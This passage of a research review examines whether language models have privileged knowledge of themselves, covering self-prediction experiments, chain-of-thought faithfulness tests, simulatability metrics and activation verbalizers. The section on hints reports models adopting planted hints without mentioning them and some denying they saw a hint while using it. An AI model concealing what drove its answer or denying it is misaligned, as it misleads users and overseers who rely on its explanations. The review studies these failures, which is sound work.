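Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this idea on 21 openly available models. Some were versions of a model called OLMo that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. The tests used pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". For each pair, the researchers calculated how much more probability a model assigned to one sentence than to the other, which shows which one it is more likely to write. They also asked the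 model which sentence was better English.

If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should follow them more closely than they follow the probabilities of a near-copy. But the correlation between answers and probabilities was no higher within one model than between near-copies, and it was only about 0.03 lower between models that had little in common. The correlations were weak, never above 0.25, even within one model. Once the researchers accounted for how similar two models' probabilities were, a model's answers matched its own probabilities slightly less well than that similarity would suggest. A second experiment, in which models chose the likelier next word in news stories, Wikipedia articles, nonsense sentences and random strings of words, gave the same result.

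The models judged grammar accurately by both methods, so they had understood the questions. For the grammar comparison, the researchers also left out pairs on which more than 95% of the models agreed, so that the test would not be so easy that every model gave the same answer. This left 294 of the 1,048 pairs.

These results do not directly contradict Binder and colleagues, because nobody had trained the 21 models to predict themselves, and the models in the earlier test also did this poorly before training. The results do raise the objection that the earlier test did not compare M1 with a near-copy of Llama. The experiment with Claude's responses partly answers this objection, because GPT-4o before and after that retraining are close relatives, and the predictions fitted the later version better where the two differed. Lindsey accepts both sets of results. He thinks models predict themselves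 better than they predict others because they can use their own learned abstractions, but that this does not show they are aware of their own processing. A near-copy would presumably share most of those abstractions.

The same three researchers, with Harvey Lederman, also examined models' reports of their sampling temperature, the randomness setting that Gemini had seemed to judge correctly from its sentence about elephants. Song and colleagues asked four models from OpenAI and Google for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft), at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Three of the four models also reported "HIGH" more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

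The models that wrote the sentences judged temperature no more accurately than other models that saw the same requests and sentences, but neither group did better than guessing. The experiment is therefore better evidence that these models can't judge temperature than that writing the sentences gives a model no advantage. The comparison would be more informative if at least one group could do the task.

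### Questions on which models disagree

Similarity between models can also hide a real advantage in self-prediction. If two models nearly always succeed and fail on the same questions, either can predict the other by predicting itself. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for an advantage that such agreement might have hidden.

They trained probes, rather than asking models, to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. The probes used activations from the end of the question, before the model began its answer. Some used the target's own activations, and others used those of a different model that had read the same question. The main experiments covered three models with 7 to 9 billion weights each (Llama, Qwen and Gemma), three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

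Over all the questions, probes on the target's own activations had no consistent advantage over probes on another model's activations. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so a probe that detects signs of Gemma's success will also be right about Llama most of the time. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not.

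On factual questions, an advantage estimated at about 5% now appeared for every model and every dataset. It was still small: after a fourth model with 32 billion weights was added, the advantage on two of the factual datasets ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 in AUC. There was no advantage in mathematics, and on one of the two mathematics datasets the outside probes did better at most layers.

A plausible explanation is that models differ in which facts they have memorised, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem itself. The layer-by-layer results support this. On factual questions, the advantage was absent in the earliest layers and became reliable between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the model, roughly where other research locates the recall of facts. The mathematics result resembles what Villuri and colleagues found on logic problems, where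 a probe on a different model did better than a probe on the target model.

Testing only on disagreements, however, exaggerates how much a model's information about its own success helps on an ordinary mix of questions, where the advantage was close to zero. A probe that relies on signs of Gemma's success does well on ordinary questions, but in this subset the target fails whenever Gemma succeeds, so the same signs lead to wrong predictions. This handicap arises only if Gemma's activations contain information specific to Gemma, so the result is still good evidence that models carry information about their own success that others lack. The probes show only that this information is present in the activations, not that a model can use it to predict itself.

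### Frontier models without special training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, reported that recent commercial and open models predict themselves better than other models do, even without training for it. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, contains 796 items in four tasks:

- predict a given word of one's own response, such as the second;
- predict which side one would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it at length;
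- identify which of several paraphrased prompts led to one of one's own responses;
- write ten clues to a secret word, from which a fresh copy of the same model must guess it.

Other models attempted the same tasks about each target model. On average, the targets scored higher on tasks about themselves than the other models did (p = 0.021, so a gap this large would be unlikely if there were no real difference).

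The result is weaker than it looks, because the competing models had seen no examples of the target's behaviour, while M2 in Binder and colleagues' test had been trained on thousands. The comparison is also with the average of the other models, not the best of them. In the published scores, a row labelled "Self Introspection" averages 64.2%, which is below five of the ten models listed. The highest, Grok 4.1 Fast, averages 66.9%. If that row pools the models' predictions of themselves, as its label suggests, some models predicted others better than models typically predicted themselves. Also, when the word task requires a model to predict its first word, the model can succeed just by starting to answer. Binder and colleagues designed their questions to prevent this shortcut.

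Naphade and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for an immediate choice in each dilemma and also for a prediction of what it would choose after long reasoning. The prediction came much closer to the eventual choice than the immediate answer did. In a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention more evenly over the dilemma's text, which accounted for about 24% of the shift in its answer. The predictions may reflect foresight, or the model may just consider a dilemma more carefully when the prompt mentions careful reasoning. In that case, another model might predict the same choice equally well, but this comparison included no other model.

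*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) gave the outsiders more information. It studied twelve model configurations, including six versions of the frontier models Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine tests of behaviour. The models predicted rates rather than single responses. For example, they predicted how often they would drop a correct answer in law or chemistry when a user objected. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates, so a perfect predictor would score close to 1.

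| What the predictor had | Model's prediction of itself | Alternative predictions |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 for the same question about AI agents in general |
| The target's record in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28 for an outside model with the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 for the question about AI agents in general; 0.35 for the average of what other models said about themselves |

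More information improved the predictions, but models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Averaging several models' answers removes some of their random errors, so the 0.35 slightly overstates how well the other models predict. In a fairer comparison, each model's predictions correlated 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of the other models. Frontier models were not detectably better than smaller ones at predicting themselves, although the margin of error leaves room for a small improvement.

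When models acted as agents under a company's policies, up to 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the individual model, which left plenty of room for self-knowledge. On a test of factual and academic ability, the figure was about 4% because the models did worse on the same subjects, so a failure to find self-knowledge there is only weak evidence that models lack it.

When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, the models' predictions improved, but their behaviour also changed, so the predictions partly described how they had behaved before the fine-tuning. The predictions of Binder and colleagues' models had tracked such changes better. Self-simulation could explain the difference, because a model can work out a single response within one calculation, but that response doesn't show how often it behaves a certain way across hundreds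 of situations.

### When the target and an outsider write from the same record

In *The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026), each model first answered 110 questions about its preferences, such as whether it would choose a rounded figure or an exact one for a headline. It then wrote a prose description of itself, which the researchers gave to a fresh copy of the same model as its instructions. They measured how closely the copy's choices matched the original's on a scale from 0 to 1.

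In one group of three models, copies that received the target model's own 500-word description of itself scored 0.904 on average, while copies that received another model's description of the target scored 0.771. This gap may reflect the writers' different materials rather than self-knowledge. The target had written freely about itself, while the outsider had worked from a list of the target's choices on 90 other questions. When the researchers gave the target the same list and instructions, its description scored only 0.781. The remaining difference of about 0.01 was well within the margin of error.

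The 90 questions were a poor source because models had answered many of them inconsistently. With a more stable set of questions, the target's descriptions scored 0.852 and the outsiders' scored 0.846. A replication on three other models, with predictions fixed in advance, also found no detectable difference between the target's descriptions and the outsiders'.

Babu and colleagues left open whether the freely written descriptions contain privileged information, since 0.904 is still higher than 0.852. But a fresh copy with no description scored about 0.98, so even the best descriptions moved the model away from its usual choices, and the freely written ones may just have disturbed it less. On average, those descriptions brought other models no closer to the choices of the model that wrote them. The matched comparison shows that a model reads its record no better than an outsider does. But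 the researchers did not tell the model that the record was its own, so the comparison does not show what it might have added had it known.

### What a fair comparison needs

The experiments conflict less than their titles suggest, because they gave the outsider very different chances.

| Study | What the outsider had | Training for the task | Advantage for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Thousands of examples of the target's behaviour | Equal for both | 13 to 17 points between Llama and GPT-4o on short responses; none on sycophancy |
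| Song and colleagues, grammar | The same questions; some outsiders were near-copies | None | None |
| Song and colleagues, temperature | The same request and sentence | None | None, but nobody beat chance |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Its own activations for the same question | Equal for the probes | Small on facts where models disagree; none in mathematics |
| Naphade and colleagues | No examples of the target's behaviour | None | Present on average |
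| Blandfort and Pawar | The target's record, or the exact questions | None in the main comparisons | 0.02 or less |
| Babu and colleagues | The same record and instructions | None | None detected |

Both models should have the same information, because a target model that has more can predict its own behaviour better than another model without any inner access. In the same way, a man who knows he sulks after losing at cards can predict his reaction better than a stranger can. Both models should also have the same training, since practice alone could explain why a trained target beats an untrained rival. Training neither model avoids that problem but may leave both unable to do the task.

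A difference in ability between the two models can distort the result in either direction. A stronger outsider may match the target's accuracy through better reasoning, even though the target has inside information, and a weaker one may do worse than the target where a more capable outsider would have done better. Swapping the models' roles, as Binder and colleagues did, is an easy way to guard against both problems. The models must also behave differently on the test items, or predicting oneself and predicting the other become the same task. Studies should report results on the full set of items as well as on those where the models disagree, because selecting items can put the outsider at a disadvantage.

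Free-text predictions also need a control for shared wording. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), one model made forecasts, a predictor tried to name in advance the considerations that would matter to them, and an extractor identified the considerations that had mattered. The researchers rotated different models through these roles. A predictor gained about one percentage point when it was also the forecaster, which could reflect self-knowledge. It gained about another point when it was also the extractor, because the same model then phrased both lists in the same way. The choice of extractor alone moved scores by 6 to 14 points. If one model had filled all three roles, the effect of its phrasing would have looked like self-knowledge.

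## Do a model's own explanations tell more than an outsider's?

Explanations are harder to check than predictions because nobody has a list of a model's true reasons to compare them with. An outsider can also write a convincing explanation for almost any answer. Testing whether the model's own explanation is more informative requires a way to score both, which the best-known early tests did not provide.

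### Hints that go unmentioned

Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that this reasoning can leave out whatever decided the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The prompt contained example multiple-choice questions with the options reordered so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked B even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning and argued for whichever option they had picked, just as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers explained their choice of stockings without mentioning position.

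In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. They added a hint to the prompt, such as "the answer is C". The models usually adopted the suggested answer, often when they would otherwise have chosen a different one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some models denied seeing a hint while using it.

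How much a reader learns also depends on whether they read the model's reasoning or only its final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open models followed a misleading hint. The models left the hint out of both their reasoning and their final answer in only 11.8% of cases, but someone who read only the final answers would have missed it more than half the time.

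Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a cause is different from giving a false one. A short text cannot describe everything in a huge calculation, so every explanation is incomplete. If a model omits a hint only for lack of space, it should mention the hint in some of its other attempts at the same question. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, at least one of 16 attempts by Gemma 3 4B, a small model, mentioned it in about 90% of cases. Two other models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts barely helped when the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares. Incompleteness therefore explains only some of the omissions, and a user who reads a single explanation may still see no mention of the hint.

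Another limitation of hint tests is that passing one doesn't show that the model has privileged access, even though failing one shows that its explanation left something out. The hint is in the prompt, so an outsider who reads the professor's opinion can guess that it influenced the model. The tests also count only the cases in which the model followed the hint, so a model that credited the professor every time would get a perfect score without adding any information.

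### Consistency between outputs

Barez and colleagues also describe a case in which researchers could compare Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation with its internal calculation. The model added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying, which anyone could have described without knowing anything about Claude.

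Carrying also gives 95, so the explanation fits the answer, and a test that compared only the two texts would find nothing wrong. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Parcalabescu and Frank make this their main objection to existing tests of faithfulness. In these tests, an experimenter changes the prompt or the written reasoning and checks whether the model's outputs still fit together, without examining the calculation behind them. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that a faithful explanation must be consistent with the model's answers. But a model could also be consistent if it produced its answers and explanations by separate processes.

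Different tests of whether explanations are faithful gave widely different results on the same 11 open models. On one dataset, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that counted as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2, an old and weak model, scored 100% on a hint test and 0% on a test that cut its reasoning short, because neither the hint nor the cut changed its answer. An unchanged answer passes the hint test but fails the other, where it is taken as a sign that the reasoning made no difference.

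Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure estimates how much each word of the prompt contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of estimates. This comes closer to the model's workings, but they still call it a measure of consistency.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) point out in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* that a model could even pass a consistency test without knowing anything about itself. In their example, Llama 2 rejects a job applicant, then edits her résumé so that it would accept her, replacing a biology degree with one in computer science. Given the new résumé in a separate conversation, it accepts her, so the edit correctly identified something that mattered to its decision. But a model that had learned what human recruiters usually want could make both the edit and the decision from that knowledge alone, and another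 model with the same knowledge could have made the same edit.

### Predicting with and without the explanation

Unlike consistency tests, simulatability tests use an outside observer, a person or model called the simulator or predictor. They measure how well this observer can predict the target's behaviour with the help of an explanation. They still compare outputs, so Parcalabescu and Frank's objection applies to them too, but they can measure how much an explanation improves a specified observer's predictions.

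*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) identified two ways a simulator can succeed without learning anything about the target's reasons. It may guess the answer from the question, or the explanation may give the answer away. One question in the paper asked what marathon runners are prone to if they push themselves too hard, and "exhaustion" was an option. The model explained that if you run too hard, "you are likely to be exhausted".

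To deal with guessing, Hase and colleagues subtracted the simulator's accuracy when it saw only the question, which is an input-only baseline. To deal with leakage, they checked whether the simulator could recover the answer from the explanation alone. They calculated the gain separately for explanations that leaked the answer and those that did not, then gave the two groups equal weight:

LAS = ½ (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for non-leaking explanations)

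Suppose 90 explanations leak the answer and raise accuracy by 20 points, while 10 do not leak it and leave accuracy unchanged. The plain average gain is 18 points, but the adjusted score, which gives the two groups equal weight, is 10. Hase and colleagues did not treat leakage as a fault in itself, since they estimated that human-written explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another.

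Another remedy is to show the simulator the target's answer to one question and ask it to predict the answer to a different one. Restating the first answer then gives the simulator no new information.

Both remedies still depend on the simulator using the explanation, and Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that language models often make little use of it. They balanced their test so that the target was right on half the items. A simulator that always gave the correct answer would therefore score 0.5. Simulators that saw only the task description and the names of the possible categories scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they must have shared many of the target's mistakes. Explanations improved these scores only slightly.

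Poché and colleagues then replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_1" so that the simulators would have to rely on the explanations. An "explanation" that only revealed which category each label stood for beat every real method, although it contained nothing about how the target made its decisions.

### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations from 18 models in the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They argued that hint tests were becoming less useful because newer models increasingly resist the hints. In their own test, a predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a second, similar question, then predicts the model's answer to the second question. It does this once with the model's explanation of its first answer and once without it.

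Their score, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so NSG is 0.30 and the predictor makes 30% fewer mistakes. A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction, 0 would mean no benefit, and a negative score would mean the explanations made the predictions worse.

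Each of seven datasets supplied 1,000 of the 7,000 pairs. In six, models judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, an employee would soon leave, or someone earned more than $50,000. The two descriptions in a pair differed in at most two features. Taking both from the dataset avoided impossible combinations, such as a woman in her thirties who had reached menopause after forty. The seventh contained dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five language models served as predictors, and four of them were also among the 18 targets.

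On average, every target's explanations raised accuracy, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. The smallest Qwen model had the lowest NSG, but Gemma 3 4B, which is also small, had the highest. GPT-5.2 scored 34.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 28.4%.

NSG varied widely by subject. Averaged over all the targets, it was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the car dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, so predictors did considerably worse after reading its explanations. Across the models, Mayne and colleagues classed about 5% to 15% of explanations as highly misleading, meaning all five predictors went wrong after reading them.

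In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car carrying four men should continue into a barrier and kill them, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. It chose to continue, and explained that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. When the women were in the car and the men were crossing, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, although by its stated principle the car should still have continued. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar principle and made the same two choices. Both models chose the option that killed the men each time, which suggests that gender mattered more than the principle.

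The models answered each question only once, so either might have answered differently on another attempt. But random variation doesn't explain most of the failures in the study. Mayne and colleagues questioned Qwen3-32B repeatedly and calculated that a predictor who knew its most common answer to every question would reach an NSG of 77.8%. Predictors who were given its explanations reached 35.6%.

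Other simulatability studies differ on whether explanations help at all. Mayne and colleagues cite positive results from *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), which tested both human and machine predictors. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used a different set of tasks and found no benefit from explanations given by models without special training.

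### The same answer, explained by another model

An explanation can help a predictor without containing anything specific to the model that wrote it. It might remind the predictor what usually matters in a diagnosis, which any competent writer could do. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. The predictors still had to predict the original target model's behavior.

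| Target's family | NSG with the target's own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations | Advantage, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

(The advantages differ slightly from the other columns because of rounding.) The target's own explanations were better in every family, and the margin of error excluded zero each time. But the other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit.

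The advantage looks even smaller when measured as raw accuracy. Predictors were right about 72% of the time without explanations, so one point of NSG equals only a little over a quarter of a point of accuracy. In every 1,000 predictions, they make roughly 75 to 100 fewer mistakes when given another model's explanation, and roughly 5 to 12 fewer again when given the target's own. The headline gain of 11% to 37% is therefore evidence that explanations are useful, but only the additional 5 to 12 corrections are evidence about privileged access.

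Much of the benefit of any explanation may come from correcting a weakness in the predictors, which tended to predict that a small change in the question would change the answer. When the target had kept its answer, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without an explanation and 18.2% with one. An explanation that identifies which features matter could correct this error whoever wrote it. The two strongest predictors made the error less often, and explanations improved their accuracy by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

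An example from the employment data shows what a model's own explanation can add. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman in her thirties would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation put most weight on how recently she had joined, while Sonnet's emphasised that her pay and position were low for someone of her age and education. In a second version of the question, she had a postgraduate degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet that she would leave. All five predictors got each model's second answer right when they had that model's explanation and wrong when they had the other's. They could not have worked out from the first question and the shared answer which model gave more weight to how long she had worked there.

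### Where the advantage might come from

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. A reasoning model may instead simply get its explanation from its written reasoning, which the other model never saw. A person with access to that reasoning could have done the same. But the Gemma models, which do not produce separate reasoning, also had an advantage. It was the smallest, and it fell to 0.8 points when the researchers included every model in each family, not just the best three.

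Stronger evidence comes from switching off reasoning in models that normally use it. A separate experiment swapped explanations between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Without reasoning, Sonnet's own explanations had an advantage of 3.4 points and GPT-5.2's an advantage of 8.9 (uncertainty range 4.5 to 13.2). The advantage did not grow steadily as the models reasoned more. The explanations that Qwen models wrote for users also helped predictors more than the models' reasoning did, perhaps because the reasoning was over five times as long.

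These results show that the advantage does not depend on hidden reasoning, but it may still depend on reasoning in the explanation itself. The researchers varied whether models gave the answer or the explanation first. When the explanation comes first, it can influence the answer. Separate results for the two orders would show whether the advantage remains when the answer comes first.

Shared phrasing is less of a concern here than in the forecasting study, where using one model to write and extract considerations inflated its score. These predictors only had to choose between two possible answers, so matching the target's vocabulary didn't improve their scores. A predictor might still find its own family's prose easier to follow, so Mayne and colleagues say they excluded predictors related to either the target or the explainer. However, their formula for the exchanged explanations excludes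 only those related to the explainer. If they followed the formula, the two conditions used somewhat different predictors. This would have helped some families and hurt others, so it probably doesn't explain an advantage in all five, but it could have changed the size of the advantage.

Shared habits are harder to rule out. A model that emphasises salary when it explains one employee's departure will probably rely on salary when it judges the next. Its explanation could therefore help a predictor even if the model had no access to the process behind its first answer. One test would be to ask the model what generally makes people leave their jobs, without showing it the case or its answer. If predictors gained as much from that general opinion, the advantage of the model's own explanations would not be evidence that the model had access to the process behind a particular answer.

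The test also put the outsider, GPT-5.2, at a disadvantage, because it was explaining its own answer and was not told that its explanation would replace Sonnet's and be used to predict Sonnet. A fairer test would tell the outsider which model it was explaining and give it some of that model's earlier decisions, as Binder and colleagues' test did.

Earlier work suggests that a record of a model's past answers could matter more than its explanations. In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to predict how two small models would answer questions about subjects such as hiring and moral dilemmas. For each new question, GPT-4 saw the ten most similar earlier questions and the target model's answers to them. Adding the target's explanations of those answers did not improve the predictions on average. The predictions did improve when the researchers gave GPT-4 explanations they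 knew to be correct, so it could use good explanations. The targets were much weaker than the models in Mayne and colleagues' study, so their explanations may have been worse.

Blandfort and Pawar's study tested predictions rather than explanations. On average, an outside analyst made better use of a model's record than the model itself did. A simpler method, averaging the behaviour of other models in the same situations, did better than either. That average had a correlation of 0.53 with the target's behaviour, without using any information from the target. If models behave this much alike, it is not surprising that another model's explanation provides most of the benefit.

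A record of a model's past decisions would be most useful where models differ, as GPT-5.2 and Sonnet did over the saleswoman. An outsider that had seen 50 of Sonnet's decisions about employees might notice that more time at the company rarely changed its prediction, and could then write an explanation at least as useful as Sonnet's own. Mayne and colleagues' result shows that a model's own explanations have an advantage over those written without such a record, but it doesn't show whether any advantage would remain over an outsider that had one.

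## Do descriptions of activations describe the model or the prompt?

When a model explains itself in conversation, an outsider who reads the same conversation can often write much the same explanation. A similar problem can arise with verbalizers, even though they start from the target model's activations, which the outsider can't see. The target computes those activations from the prompt, so they contain a great deal of information about it. A verbalizer could recover the prompt, comment on it sensibly, and appear to be describing the model's thoughts.

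### Two earlier warnings

Researchers who study image classifiers ran into a similar problem in 2018. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. People tended to judge these maps by eye, so a map that highlighted the bird in a photograph looked right. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a classifier.

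They then replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down, and drew new maps for the same images. Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced the same maps even after the classifier had lost everything it had learned. Maps based on plain gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would change the output, did depend on the weights. With two other methods, a viewer could still make out the bird after several layers had been randomized, but the signed values in the map no longer correlated with the original ones.

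In another test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. They argued that if an explanation of a CT scan stays the same when random diagnoses replace the real ones in training, it explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses. Failing such a test is more informative than passing it, since a map that changes with the weights may still highlight the wrong pixels.

Probes have a related weakness. A probe can predict a word's part of speech from a language model's activations with about 97% accuracy, but it may have learned grammar itself and be using the activations only to identify the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The activations of ELMo, the early model they studied, could not contain these tags, so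 a probe could learn them only by memorising them. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random one, while a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The linear probe's success on the real task is much better evidence about ELMo because that probe was worse at memorising.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* accepts the need for controls but objects to this one. The random task always gives "love" the same tag, although in real English it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The task therefore rewards pure memorisation and looks little like language. Researchers have since adapted the idea. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, uses control labels to check that its probes detect more than an activation's position in the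 chain of thought.

Both warnings lead to the same test for any supposed description of a model, which is to hold the input fixed, change the model, and see whether the description changes. The test is stronger if the experimenter knows what she changed, because she can then check that the description changed to match. It matters even more for verbalizers than for probes, because a verbalizer can use its own knowledge to infer "France" from "Lyon", which a linear probe cannot do.

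### Turning activations into words

Li and colleagues tested two ways of producing such descriptions, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). In Patchscopes and a very similar method called SelfIE, both from 2024, researchers run the target on a text and copy one activation, usually the one for the last token. They then run the verbalizer on a separate prompt with a gap to fill, such as "The name of the city is", and replace one of the verbalizer's own activations with the copy. The verbalizer continues writing as if it had computed that activation itself. If the verbalizer is a copy of the target, this needs no training, because both models represent information in the same way. If it is a different model, researchers must first fit a mapping from the target's activations to the verbalizer's.

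LIT copies the activations for every token at one layer, and it requires training. The researchers fine-tune the verbalizer on the LatentQA dataset, which pairs activations from conversations with questions about them. In some conversations, the assistant had instructions to talk like a pirate, and a question might be about the assistant's tone.

The usual scoring is more lenient for Patchscopes than for LIT. Patchscopes gets one attempt for each layer of the verbalizer, while LIT gets only one in total. Patchscopes scores a point if any of its attempts contains the right answer in the first 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

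### Facts that the prompt implies

Earlier work had tested these methods on simple facts. For example, the target model processes a text about the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency. Li and colleagues added an input-only baseline, in which the model that served as verbalizer received the text and the question as an ordinary prompt, without activations.

They also trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages from web pages to reconstruct text from activations. They gave these reconstructions, errors included, to an ordinary copy of Llama 3 and asked it the same questions. The table shows the share of correct answers when Llama 3 was both target and verbalizer.

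| Fact | Patchscopes | LIT | Original text only | Reconstructed text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Food's country | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Product's company | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

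The input-only baseline matched LIT on average and easily beat Patchscopes. With another model, Ministral, it beat both, scoring 0.68 against 0.61 for LIT and 0.27 for Patchscopes. A high score on these questions is therefore no evidence that a verbalizer has learned anything about the target beyond the text the target was processing. LIT had a significant advantage on the two questions about athletes, but it did significantly worse on food.

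The reconstructions show that the text survives in the activations well enough to support the same answers. LIT's verbalizer could therefore have recovered "United States" from the activations and supplied "dollar" from its own knowledge. This addresses an argument that the baseline alone left open, that the verbalizer must have read "dollar" from the activations because it never saw the text. Li and colleagues showed only that LIT's scores would look the same if it worked this way, not that it does.

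When a prompt implies a fact and a verbalizer's output includes it, the experimenter learns that the target has retained the relevant part of the prompt. That may be worth knowing, since a model could in principle lose such information as it processes a text, but it doesn't show that the target inferred the fact or used it. Later work has not always distinguished retaining the information from inferring or using the fact. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) generated its questions under the instruction that the source text alone must support the answers, and an input-only method can answer such questions.

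### Facts that only the target has learned

Li and colleagues tested for information the prompt could not supply by using PersonaQA, their dataset of invented people. Each person has a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music, but the prompt mentions only the person's name.

In the basic version of PersonaQA, each person's attributes fit the associations of their name. LIT got the country right 72% of the time, but an ordinary Llama 3 that had never seen the biographies got 36% by guessing from the name. Part of the gap arose because LIT had been trained to answer briefly, while the ordinary model often used up its 20 tokens before answering. PersonaQA-Shuffled removes the clue by assigning the same attributes at random, and LIT's accuracy for countries fell to 3%. When the target model had been trained on the shuffled facts, LIT's descriptions matched the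 original facts better than the shuffled ones, so LIT was probably still guessing from names.

In PersonaQA-Fantasy, both the people and their attributes are invented, and Patchscopes and LIT scored zero on all six attributes. Li and colleagues had checked that the target model knew the facts, but a fact stored in the weights need not appear in the activations for a bare name. The verbalizer would also have had to spell out made-up words it had never seen. The shuffled version avoids made-up words because its answers are ordinary foods and countries, but LIT still never exceeded 8% on any attribute. Patchscopes reached 24% for sports and 27% for board games, which Li and colleagues attributed to its many attempts at questions with few possible answers.

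They then varied which of the two models had learned the invented facts, using a larger set of 200 people with at most ten possible answers per attribute. These are averages over the six attributes (the top row comes from the earlier, smaller set):

| Models that had learned the facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0% | 0% |
| Target and verbalizer | 35% | 24% |
| Verbalizer only | 37% | 27% |

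The verbalizer was right just as often about a target that had never encountered these people as about the target in the middle row, which knows the facts. A faithful description of the first target would not have contained the facts, so the verbalizer must have recognised the names and answered from its own memory. Without this comparison, the large rise in accuracy in the middle row would look like a success. Answers from the verbalizer's own memory are a practical danger for auditors, because a verbalizer could report that a model knows how to make a poison when only the verbalizer does.

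Li and colleagues drew a limited conclusion. They tested models with about 8 billion parameters, mostly on question answering, and thought verbalization could still be useful under better controls. The activations may also have contained little information about the attributes, since a linear probe trained directly on them found the right attribute only about a quarter of the time.

### Activation Oracles

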